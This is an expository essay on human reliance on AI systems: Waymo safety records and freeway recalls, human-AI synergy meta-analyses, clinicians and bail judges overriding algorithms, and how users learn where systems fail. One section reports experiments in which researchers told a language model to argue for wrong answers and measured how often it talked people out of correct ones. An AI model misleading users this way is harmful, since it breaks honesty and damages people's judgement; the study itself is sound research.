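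Copies of one program share every blind spot, whereas an application that confuses one human loan officer will probably not confuse the others, because their blind spots differ. The program's average error rate may be no higher than the officers', but its errors come in clusters, and using one copy to check another doesn't help. Shared software also makes test records look longer than they are. If a hundred driverless cars with the same software pass the same roadworks on the same night, their success is closer to one test than to a hundred.

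### Waymo's record on city streets

Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has one of the longest public records of any autonomous system. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's own analysis found 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is an 82% reduction, or 841 fewer crashes over that distance. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

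Waymo reports no crashes of this most serious kind in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so the 3/*n* rule applies there, with miles in place of tests. In Los Angeles the cars drove 67.1 million miles, which gives an upper bound of about 0.04 serious crashes per million miles. The human rate there is 0.15, so there is good evidence that the cars do better. In Atlanta they drove only 8.6 million miles, which gives a bound of 0.35, well above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over that distance, so Atlanta's perfect record could easily be luck. Anyone who thinks the cars are safer there is relying on results from the other cities, which is reasonable to the extent that Atlanta's streets are similar.

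Waymo chose the method of comparison and has an interest in the result, but it bases its counts on crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes the data for others to check. Human drivers fail to report many of their crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate, using a national estimate that may not fit every city.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide a partial outside check in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They dealt with unreported crashes differently, by reading the description of each incident from 2021 to 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. By this standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) adds that they had 81% fewer injury crashes,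 close to Waymo's own figure. However, the study covered only about 50 million miles, and its results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. It also relied on Waymo for the mileage and crash descriptions, so it checks the company's analysis more than its data.

A passenger taking a Waymo across Phoenix can therefore reasonably believe that the trip is less likely to involve an injury than the same trip with an average human driver. The comparison with a careful driver is less certain, because the human average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The passenger also cannot conclude much about fatal crashes alone, because Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare them. The figures also combine many versions of the software, and none of the cities in the analysis gets much snow.

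### Waymo's record on freeways

Both analyses exclude freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a comparison. The 82% figure is therefore not evidence about freeway driving, however many miles it is based on.

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes closed for construction. According to a recall filing quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving, issued a recall and later resumed the service. Seven copies of one program can easily make the same mistake on the same day for the same reason, which would be unlikely with seven human drivers.

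The problem came back, with eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on Route 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It called them an "imminent hazard" and noted that the new incidents had followed corrective measures taken after those in May (KQED, 2026, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips nationwide.

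Waymo's cars have had similar trouble with stopped school buses, which American drivers must not pass while the red lights are flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo issued a software update in late 2025 to correct this, but that most of the violations now under federal investigation happened afterwards. When a developer announces that it has fixed a fault, the new version should be tested, and users should wait for the results before relying on it.

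The freeway incidents justify believing that the cars had a recurring fault in handling closed lanes, and that nobody had good grounds for relying on them there. The incidents do not show that the cars are worse than people on freeways in general, or even at roadworks, because nobody has published how many closures the cars passed correctly or how often human drivers make the same mistake. They also do little to weaken the cars' record on city streets, though they do show that a system with an excellent average can be bad at one particular thing.

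Waymo says that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. That is welcome, but it is weak evidence that such incidents are harmless. Even if the eleven incidents in October and November were independent of each other, the absence of injuries is compatible with an injury rate of almost one in four. A construction worker standing behind the cones would be right to want the cars kept away, and the regulator did not need to wait for an injury before acting.

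According to Potter, the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones before it reopens the freeways, and Waymo is still testing there with trained specialists behind the wheel. Under the 3/*n* rule, for example, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters with closures and no mistakes to show with 95% confidence that a car wrongly enters fewer than one closure in 1,000. The encounters would have to span different sites and conditions, and if Waymo changed the relevant software halfway through, the earlier ones would count for less.

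## When a human who can override the system improves the result

The specialists behind the wheel in Waymo's freeway tests can take over if a car heads for a closed lane. This can prevent mistakes, but they can also take over when the car was about to do the right thing. Whether they make the trip safer depends on how often each happens. The software's track record alone is not enough to judge this, because the outcome now depends on the person and the system together.

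### Augmentation and synergy

Researchers who study people working with AI compare the scores of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. They call the result augmentation if the pair does better than the human alone, and synergy if the pair does better than either alone. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 75% of scans correctly, a program 85%, and the doctor using the program 80%. This is augmentation but not synergy, because patients would get more accurate diagnoses from the program by itself.

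Augmentation is a sensible standard when the law or medical ethics requires a doctor to make the decision, because the hospital only needs to know whether doctors do better with the program than without it. But a hospital deciding whether to let doctors overrule the program needs to know whether the doctor and program together do better than the program alone, which augmentation does not measure.

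### The average result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people did better with AI than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but human-AI pairs did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23.

The scale lets researchers combine experiments that measure different things, such as accuracy and writing quality. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the average scores of two groups and *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary within the groups, then

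*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*

where *J* is slightly less than 1 and corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. In an exam with a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.64 is a gain of 6.4 points and a *g* of −0.23 is a loss of 2.3.

The averages combine two kinds of experiment with very different results. Where the human was better than the AI, the pair beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the pair fell short of it by 0.54. One research team tested several tasks with AI that was right 73% of the time. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all its suggestions. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to distrust advice about it.

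Most of the AI systems in those experiments were simple classifiers that predate today's models, as Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. The results have changed little with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators, and uses AI agents to find and read the papers and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People did better with AI than alone by 0.53, but people and AI together did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35.

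The second figure is much less certain than the first. It comes from only 171 results in 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues removed eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank to 0.20. Some of the shortfall may also come from comparing the combination with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher alone. Each score includes some random error, and luck is likely to have raised the higher one. This makes synergy look rarer than it is when the human and the AI are about equally good, but it cannot explain large shortfalls where the AI is clearly better.

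In the 2026 analysis, pairs showed more augmentation and more synergy when the human and the AI handled different parts of the work. This may be because each can do what it does best, and nobody has to decide whose answer to accept. The 2024 analysis found no significant effect of dividing the work, but only three of its experiments had assigned the parts in advance.

Explanations from the AI went with more augmentation in 2026, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link with synergy. That is what one would expect if explanations mainly persuade people to follow the AI more often. Following a better adviser raises a person's score towards the adviser's, but the pair can only overtake the adviser if the person also catches some of its mistakes. (*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the papers from 2024, tentatively links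 explanations to synergy when people also find out whether they were right.)

Vaccaro and colleagues describe these links as exploratory. Experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers tested many possible links without adjusting for the number of tests. They also note that smaller experiments reported larger gains from AI, which can be a sign that disappointing small studies went unpublished. The analysis covers only peer-reviewed papers in English, and the researchers checked the AI agents' work on samples of 30 papers at each stage. Results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide for any particular hospital or bank, which would need to know what makes a human-AI pair succeed.

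### Counting right and wrong overrides

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, answer that question with some simple mathematics. A doctor faces a yes-or-no question, such as whether a knee is injured. The doctor forms a first view, sees the AI's advice and makes a final decision. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. Campagner and colleagues counted how often each pattern occurred in several clinical studies, including these two:

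| Doctor's first view | AI's advice | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal endoscopy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | 947 | 6,464 |

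Suppose first that doctors never change an answer on which they and the AI agree. The final decision can then differ from the AI's advice only when a doctor overrides it. A right override gives the pair a correct answer that the AI alone would have missed, and a wrong override costs the pair an answer that the AI had got right. Therefore:

pair's correct answers − AI's correct answers = right overrides − wrong overrides

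A doctor and an AI working together beat the AI alone exactly when the doctor's right overrides outnumber the wrong ones. Campagner and colleagues call this condition *human correction*. The pair beats the doctor alone exactly when doctors who give way to the AI are usually right to do so, which is *algorithmic correction*. The pair achieves synergy exactly when both conditions hold.

If the AI is more accurate than the doctor, overrides that are mostly right are enough by themselves to improve the result. The AI is right in most disagreements, so if the doctor is right in most of those where they override it, the AI must be right in most of those where they give way.

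The idea that people should sometimes overrule a good prediction goes back at least to the psychologist Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas in 1954. A formula might predict very accurately whether a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Researchers now use "broken-leg cases" to mean those in which a person correctly sees that a usually reliable prediction has failed. People also see exceptions where there are none, so human correction improves the result only if they spot real exceptions more often than they imagine false ones.

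In the knee study, 12 radiologists judged MRI scans with advice from a simulated AI system, and their overrides made the results worse than the AI's own. They rightly kept their own answer against the AI's 202 times and wrongly kept it 238 times, a net loss of 36 correct answers. They lost another ten by changing answers on which they and the AI had agreed, correcting one and spoiling 11. Together, the radiologists and the AI therefore gave 46 fewer correct answers out of 1,548 than the AI alone, and scored 0.77 against its 0.80. The radiologists had scored 0.76 without the AI, so its advice helped them slightly, but they would have done better by always taking it.

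In the colorectal study, 21 endoscopists watched 504 video clips of growths in the bowel and judged whether each was an adenoma, a type that can turn into cancer. When the AI disagreed with them, they were right to keep their own view 954 times and wrong to do so 251 times. Switching to the AI's view also helped more often than it hurt, with 827 good switches and 540 bad ones. Endoscopists working with the AI scored 0.80, compared with 0.77 for endoscopists alone and 0.73 for the AI alone.

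*Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022) reports how the endoscopists in the colorectal study decided whether to follow the program. The program labelled each growth while the video played, and its label could change or disappear from one frame to the next. Nobody explained to the endoscopists how it reached its labels, but they treated a steady label as a sign of confidence and a flickering one as a sign of doubt. Their readings were useful, because the program was right 91% of the time when they rated its confidence as very high and 67% when they rated it as very low. When they disagreed with the program, they adopted its label in 89% of the cases where it seemed very confident and in 28% of those where it seemed least confident. Users can therefore override an opaque system sensibly if its visible behaviour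 is a good guide to when it is likely to be wrong.

However, the AI's score of 0.73 makes the pair look better than it was. The score counts every output that an endoscopist found unclear or failed to notice as the AI's mistake, and these make up about half of its counted mistakes. In some of the 954 correct overrides, therefore, the endoscopist had seen no clear advice to override. When Reverberi and colleagues had software read the AI's output, still counting "uncertain" as wrong, the AI scored 79.3%, just below the pair's 80.2%. The endoscopists clearly did better with the AI than without it, but the evidence that they improved on the AI's own performance is weak.

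### The dominance trap

Campagner and colleagues analysed seven clinical datasets and found synergy in three. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and human correction failed. They call this the "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong AI discourages doctors from intervening, so its remaining mistakes go uncorrected.

The pattern matches the 2024 meta-analysis, but the counts do not support that explanation. In the four failures, doctors kept their own view in between 68% and 87% of disagreements. They wrongly kept it at least five times as often as they wrongly gave way, so they were overriding the AI too readily. Having to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's advice may have encouraged this. In the colorectal study, where endoscopists made their assisted diagnoses at least two weeks after their unaided ones, they kept their earlier view in only 47% of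 disagreements.

Seven datasets, three of them from a single large study, are also too few to show that the AI's strength was the cause. All four failures involved simulated AI, while two of the three successes involved real products. A simulated system may lack the signs of uncertainty that helped the endoscopists.

But there is a sound mathematical reason to expect that overriding gets harder as AI improves. Suppose that a doctor is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the odds that the doctor is the one who is right are

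[*h* / (1 − *h*)] × [(1 − *a*) / *a*]

As an AI improves, a doctor who overrides it is more likely to be wrong, even if the doctor's own skill has not declined. If both are right on 80% of scans, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the AI improves to 95% and the doctor stays at 80%, the doctor is right in only about 17% of disagreements. If the AI reaches 99%, the figure falls to 4%, and nearly every override is a mistake. The doctor's chances are even lower if both tend to misread the same difficult scans.

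To make an override an even bet against the 99% system, the doctor would need evidence that is about 25 times as likely to turn up when the system is wrong as when it is right. A feeling that the scan looks odd is unlikely to be that strong, but a note in the patient's file about a metal implant might be if the implant is missing from the program's data, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. So the better the system, the more a justified override depends on information the system lacks or on an independent check of its answer, and the less it can depend on the user's own opinion about the same data.

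Many AI systems already outperform experts on well-defined tasks, which puts more users in this position. However, the relevant *a* is the system's accuracy in cases like the one at hand. A user who recognises a weak spot, such as closed freeway lanes for Waymo's cars, may therefore be much more likely to improve the result by overriding the system than they would be in an average case.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In the knee study, the radiologists made 238 wrong overrides and 202 right ones. If the mistakes they prevented were on average at least 18% more harmful than the ones they introduced, the overrides did no harm overall. This could justify letting people override a more accurate system when its mistakes are rare but severe, though the case is weaker if the people also make severe mistakes.

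Campagner and colleagues recommend several remedies. Designers could have a system indicate how reliable it is in each case, or have it give no advice when the risk of a broken-leg case is high. Trainers could show users examples of its errors. These suggestions fit the evidence from the endoscopists reasonably well. Campagner and colleagues also suggest that users record their own judgement before seeing the advice, but this has less support because, by their account, users did so in all seven studies and four of the studies failed.

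Hospital records offer a better test of whether people stop overriding a system as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as their hospital system introduced a program that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of its positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. This could be the complacency that Campagner and colleagues fear, or the radiologists may have learned that the program was usually right. We cannot tell from the falling rate alone, since it does not show which rejections were correct.

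The study also has some evidence about the opposite kind of override, in which a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the program had not found. In 54% of these patients' follow-up scans within 30 days, neither the radiologist nor the program found a clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably false alarms. But the 54% is not an error rate, because treatment can dissolve a clot and doctors do not choose patients for a second scan at random.

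### Following advice too often, or in the wrong cases

Telling people who accept bad advice to trust the system less helps only if they follow it too often. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that people can also follow advice about as often as they should but in the wrong cases. They call the performance lost by following advice too often or too rarely *reliance loss*, and the performance lost by failing to tell good advice from bad *discrimination loss*.

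Comparing real people with two ideal decision-makers separates reliance loss from discrimination loss. The first ideal decision-maker makes the best choice in every case, given the information available. The second must follow the AI as often as the real person did, but chooses the best cases for doing so. The reliance loss is the gap in performance between the two ideals, and the discrimination loss is the gap between the second ideal and the real person.

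The knee study gives a rough example if we assume the ideal decision-makers have perfect hindsight. The radiologists and the AI disagreed 507 times, and the radiologists deferred to the AI 67 times. The first ideal decision-maker gets all 507 right. The second also defers 67 times, but only when the AI is right, and otherwise keeps the radiologist's view, which gives 290 correct answers. The radiologists got 248. Of the 259 answers they got wrong, 217 were reliance loss and 42 were discrimination loss. Their main problem was that they deferred too rarely, and following the AI every time would have given them 284 correct answers.

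Guo and colleagues found the opposite in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues with law-school admission questions. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. Help in recognising the AI's bad answers could therefore have improved their results far more than a general warning about the AI. Guo and colleagues' main estimate of ideal performance is too generous, because it comes close to hindsight when every question is different, but a more cautious estimate led them to the same conclusions.

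Their method can also show when little synergy was possible. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from knowing the participants' opinions. The human-AI pairs' failure to beat the AI in that experiment is therefore not evidence that people handled its advice badly.

A person and an AI can do well together even if the person handles some of the advice badly. In one of Campagner and colleagues' datasets, on the severity of ulcerative colitis, doctors who were wrong at first rejected the AI's correct advice 345 times and accepted it only 174 times. The pair still scored 0.84, against 0.83 for the doctors alone and 0.80 for the AI alone, because the doctors also rejected its wrong advice 494 times and so were usually right when they rejected its advice.

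### Who should be able to override

Experiments on appropriate reliance rarely involve people doing their own jobs. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured it, 20 of which used novices. Attempts to improve people's reliance helped in seven studies and made it worse in five. Studies of professionals at work are harder to carry out, partly because nobody sees what would have happened if they had decided differently.

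Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared bail judges' decisions with an algorithm's recommendations in a large American city. The algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again and recommended release or detention, but judges often overrode it. How detained defendants would have behaved if released cannot be observed directly. The researchers could estimate it because courts assigned cases to judges roughly at random and some judges released many more people than others. They then estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release, with each judge's release rate unchanged. Keeping the release rate fixed separates a judge's skill at predicting risk from the judge's leniency.

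On average, the overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The court could therefore reduce misconduct by taking away every judge's power to override, but it would also lose the better decisions of the judges who used that power well.

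Those judges had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to have been how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, although that arrest was almost no evidence about the later defendants.

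## How people learn where a system fails

The bail judges who improved on the algorithm seem to have done so by using information it lacked. A user can also improve on a system by knowing which cases it tends to get wrong, and can learn this without seeing inside it. Wood argues that familiarity with a system helps people predict and trust it, but adds that trust based on familiarity may not lead directly to good predictions. Someone can use a program for years, become comfortable with it and still not know when it fails.

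Suppose a radiologist uses a program that marks fractures on X-rays. Over several months, she notices that it does well on wrists and ankles but misses some cracked ribs. The next time it marks nothing on a chest X-ray, she examines the ribs herself. She is using what she has learned about the program's *error boundary*, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

Her picture of where the program fails may be wrong for several reasons. She may never find out about some of the ribs it missed. She may think it fails on ribs when it actually fails on the thin bones of elderly patients. Or the developer may release an update that handles ribs well and wrists badly.

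### Learning the boundary in a game

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, used an online game to study how people learn where an AI fails. Paid workers inspect objects on an assembly line with help from an AI called Marvin, which labels each one defective or not. A worker who accepts a correct label earns 4 cents, and one who accepts a wrong label loses 16 cents. The worker can instead run a perfect check, which earns nothing. The game decides at random which objects are defective, so workers can't get better at spotting defects and can only learn when to trust Marvin. For example, Marvin might be wrong about every blue square and right about everything else.

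Marvin starts out 80% accurate. Accepting every label earns an average of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object, the same as checking every object. A worker who knows where Marvin fails can accept the correct labels and check the rest, which earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Any reliable profit therefore depends on this knowledge. Workers learned where Marvin fails more easily when few features defined the failures and when Marvin always failed on objects with those features, rather than only sometimes.

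### When the boundary moves

Halfway through the game's 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some workers, the new version made only some of the old mistakes, such as failing on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. These workers did better than they would have without an update. For others, the new version made new mistakes, and they lost money while learning when it failed. They did worse than workers who kept the less accurate Marvin.

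In the worst case, all the new mistakes are on objects that Marvin used to get right. A worker who still trusts the old boundary then accepts 80 labels in every 100, of which 15 are now wrong, and earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. The same worker earned 320 cents before the update and would earn 340 after learning the new boundary perfectly. The better Marvin therefore raises this worker's earnings by at most 20 cents per 100 objects, but can lower them by 300 cents until the worker learns the new boundary.

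Bansal and colleagues measure the compatibility of an update with a score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

Researchers used ordinary training to build programs that predict reoffending, hospital deaths and loan defaults, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. The second version performed better in every comparison, but it kept only 40% to 76% of the first version's correct answers. An update that adds no new mistakes would keep 100%. Real updates may be less drastic than a 25-fold increase in data, but the result shows that developers cannot assume a more accurate version will keep the old one's strengths.

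Developers can raise the compatibility score by adding a penalty during training for mistakes that the old version did not make. In the experiments, a modest increase in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, but a large increase reduced it more. Whether the added compatibility is worth the lost accuracy depends on the users. A hospital might reasonably prefer a program that is 98% accurate to one that is 95% accurate, even if the new one makes mistakes about elderly patients that the old one did not. But its doctors would need to know about those mistakes before they relied on it. Running both versions on the same cases and listing the differences would give them some warning, even if nobody could explain why the answers had changed.

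A system can also get worse without warning. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, re-analysed an experiment in which people chose chess moves with an AI's advice. After 20 rounds, the quality of the advice fell from 80% to 20% for some players. These players had chosen good moves 70% of the time before the change, but did so only 21% of the time in the next five rounds and 33% in the five after that. The moves they chose before seeing the advice showed no similar drop in quality, so the harm came from the advice. By the end of those ten rounds, which is a short time to adapt, only about 8% of the players whose earlier results were good enough to compare had regained at least 90% of their previous performance.

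General suspicion of a system is a poor substitute for knowing where it fails. In another experiment that Liu re-analysed, people judged art with an AI's help. Those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right, probably because they resisted good advice as well as bad.

### Drawing the boundary in the wrong place

A user who knows which past cases a system got wrong still has to decide what those cases have in common. This is difficult with language models because they can do so many different things. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example in which a better model can produce worse results. One model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, even though it is simpler. People who see the second model solve advanced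 problems may give it all three kinds of problem, and if they give it equal numbers of each, a third of the answers will be wrong. People who give the first model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 guesses to find out how people generalise from one of a language model's answers to another. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. They didn't change it for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. When people did become more confident, they could be badly wrong. For example, the model Llama 2 correctly tracked football players as they swapped positions in one puzzle, then failed at an almost identical one.

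The researchers trained a small language model on these guesses to predict people's beliefs, and used it to compare eight larger models. GPT-4 did best when the researchers assumed people would use a model if they were at least 50% confident in it. It did worst when they required 99% confidence, although the differences were small. The comparison relies on predicted beliefs rather than decisions people actually made, and newer models have long replaced all eight. It is weak evidence about which models people should use today, but the problem it illustrates can arise with any model that handles some hard tasks yet fails at ones people expect to be easier.

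An AI system that fails in unexpected places may be less of a problem if people can learn where it fails. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Bids averaged 27 cents after one failure and 21 cents after five. Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than failures on hard ones.

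Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may care less about whether a system's abilities resemble a human's than about whether those abilities are predictable. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic and can do almost nothing else, but nobody finds it confusing. However, their experiment measured how much participants would pay to use the tool, so it cannot show how well participants had learned which diagrams it would get wrong.

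Behaviour that looks intelligent can also mislead people about where a system will fail. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes an AI that played the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person. It seemed to dodge enemies by turning into a side street at the last moment. But when the researchers removed enemies or marked parts of the board as already visited, its score collapsed. It had learned good moves for the situations it usually met, but no general rule for avoiding enemies. Somebody who had watched it play a thousand normal games would still have made bad predictions about a slightly different board. They would have needed to change the conditions to find out where it failed.

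The same team's main study, part of an explainable AI programme run by the US military research agency DARPA, tested whether explanations could correct such misunderstandings. Players of the strategy game StarCraft II could choose when to use an AI helper that did well in some situations but badly in others. They played first alone, then with the helper, and then with the helper after receiving explanations of its behaviour. The explanations helped them understand its weaknesses and improved their results, because they knew better when to use it. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. The players brought expectations from other computer games, which were often badly wrong and hard to change.

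This result is some evidence against the view that explanations do little for people who are new to a system, but the explanations here were unusual. Players could replay a game, select one of the AI's actions, and see which conditions had led to it and how well the AI predicted it would do. They could study how the AI behaved across situations, without having to judge a single explanation in a few seconds. Explanations of this kind may work by helping people become familiar with a system faster, which would be compatible with most of what Wood claims.

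### Finding out what was right

In the Marvin game, workers learn immediately whether each label was correct. People who ask a chatbot for medical or career advice may wait months to learn whether it was right, or never learn. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four experiments on how much this difference in feedback matters.

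Participants answered 30 difficult questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with a language model for up to five minutes each and could change their answers. The researchers had told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, some participants got a model that always argued for the correct answer and others got one that never did. Some experiments also included a model that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often it changed participants' minds.

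In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. The model persuaded 95% of those it had always advised correctly and 61% of those it had always misled. In the second, 128 students did not see the correct answers, and the model persuaded 90% of those it had always advised correctly and 89% of those it had given four wrong answers in a row.

In both experiments, the participant had felt unsure about the fifth question, which made persuasion easier. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test because the participant had answered the fifth question correctly with about 95% confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The researchers also chose at random who would see the correct answers. The table shows how often the model talked participants out of their correct answer.

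| Model's record in the first four conversations | Participants saw the correct answers | Participants did not see them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Participants who saw the correct answers relied much more on the model with the good record. Those who did not see them showed no such learning, and the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The pattern was similar when the model gave a one-line hint instead of having a conversation, although hints persuaded far fewer people. This suggests that participants learned from the model's record and did not need to build a rapport with it.

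The 67% also shows a limit to what feedback can teach. These participants had correctly learned that the model was usually right, and as a result most of them gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of. They had learned how often the model was right, but in this experiment they could not have learned which questions it would get right, because its mistakes depended on the researchers' instructions and followed no pattern in the questions.

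Participants without feedback often rejected the model's false claims, but this did not make them more suspicious of it later. In the early conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, it changed their minds 81% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 48% of the time if it was not. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable.

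The fourth experiment compared a newer model, GPT-5, with human advisers, and everyone receiving advice saw the correct answers. Across all conversations, the model persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for the human advisers. In the first conversation, before it had a track record, it already persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it. A mixed record then reduced its influence, while a perfect record raised it only slightly, if at all. Familiarity with chatbots may therefore mainly lower trust to a reasonable level, though people often think of familiarity as building trust.

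These experiments probably make people look more persuadable than they are when the stakes are real. Participants received no reward for correct answers, and a model instructed to defend a falsehood may be more persuasive than one that gives a wrong answer by mistake. Five short conversations are also weak evidence about people who have used a chatbot for years. But years of use without feedback might not help, since participants who did not see the correct answers became no better at judging the model as the conversations went on.

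A lack of feedback may also explain some of the disappointing results for people working with AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers. Average synergy was slightly positive with feedback (*g* = 0.12) and slightly negative without it (−0.17), but both estimates are compatible with zero. When the AI explained its advice, the difference was larger, with synergy at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it.

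This fits the idea that feedback lets people learn which explanations to believe. But no experiment in the re-analysis compared people who received feedback with otherwise similar people who did not, so other differences between the studies could be responsible. The estimate for explanations with feedback is also based on only 24 results, and its range of plausible values includes zero.

### When feedback changes nothing

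People can receive feedback on a system and still not revise their opinion of it. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 240 people used AI advice on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 tasks, they learned whether the AI had been right, then estimated how likely it was to be right in future.

The researchers compared these estimates with a standard rule. Suppose a person starts with an estimate *p* and gives it as much weight as *S* past cases. After *c* correct answers and *f* wrong ones, the new estimate should be

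(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

If a user starts out believing that a system is right 80% of the time, and gives that belief the weight of ten cases, one correct answer should raise the estimate to about 82%, while one wrong answer should lower it to about 73%. The wrong answer changes the estimate more because the user expected it less.

On average, people's estimates moved only about half as far as the rule required. But 67% of the estimates did not change at all, and those that did moved almost as far as they should have. Some of the unchanged estimates may reflect rounding, since few people would bother to move a slider from 80 to 82. But rounding is unlikely to explain them all, because participants who never changed an estimate in all 30 tasks received feedback just as surprising as everyone else's, yet ended up an average of 30 percentage points from the AI's true accuracy,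 compared with 21 for the other participants.

Biswas and colleagues propose testing whether running summaries of the AI's results would help. A radiologist who sees "wrong on 6 of the last 20 rib X-rays" might take more notice than one who learned about the six mistakes one at a time over several months. The summary would have to group cases by type, because an overall accuracy figure would not show how well the AI reads rib X-rays.

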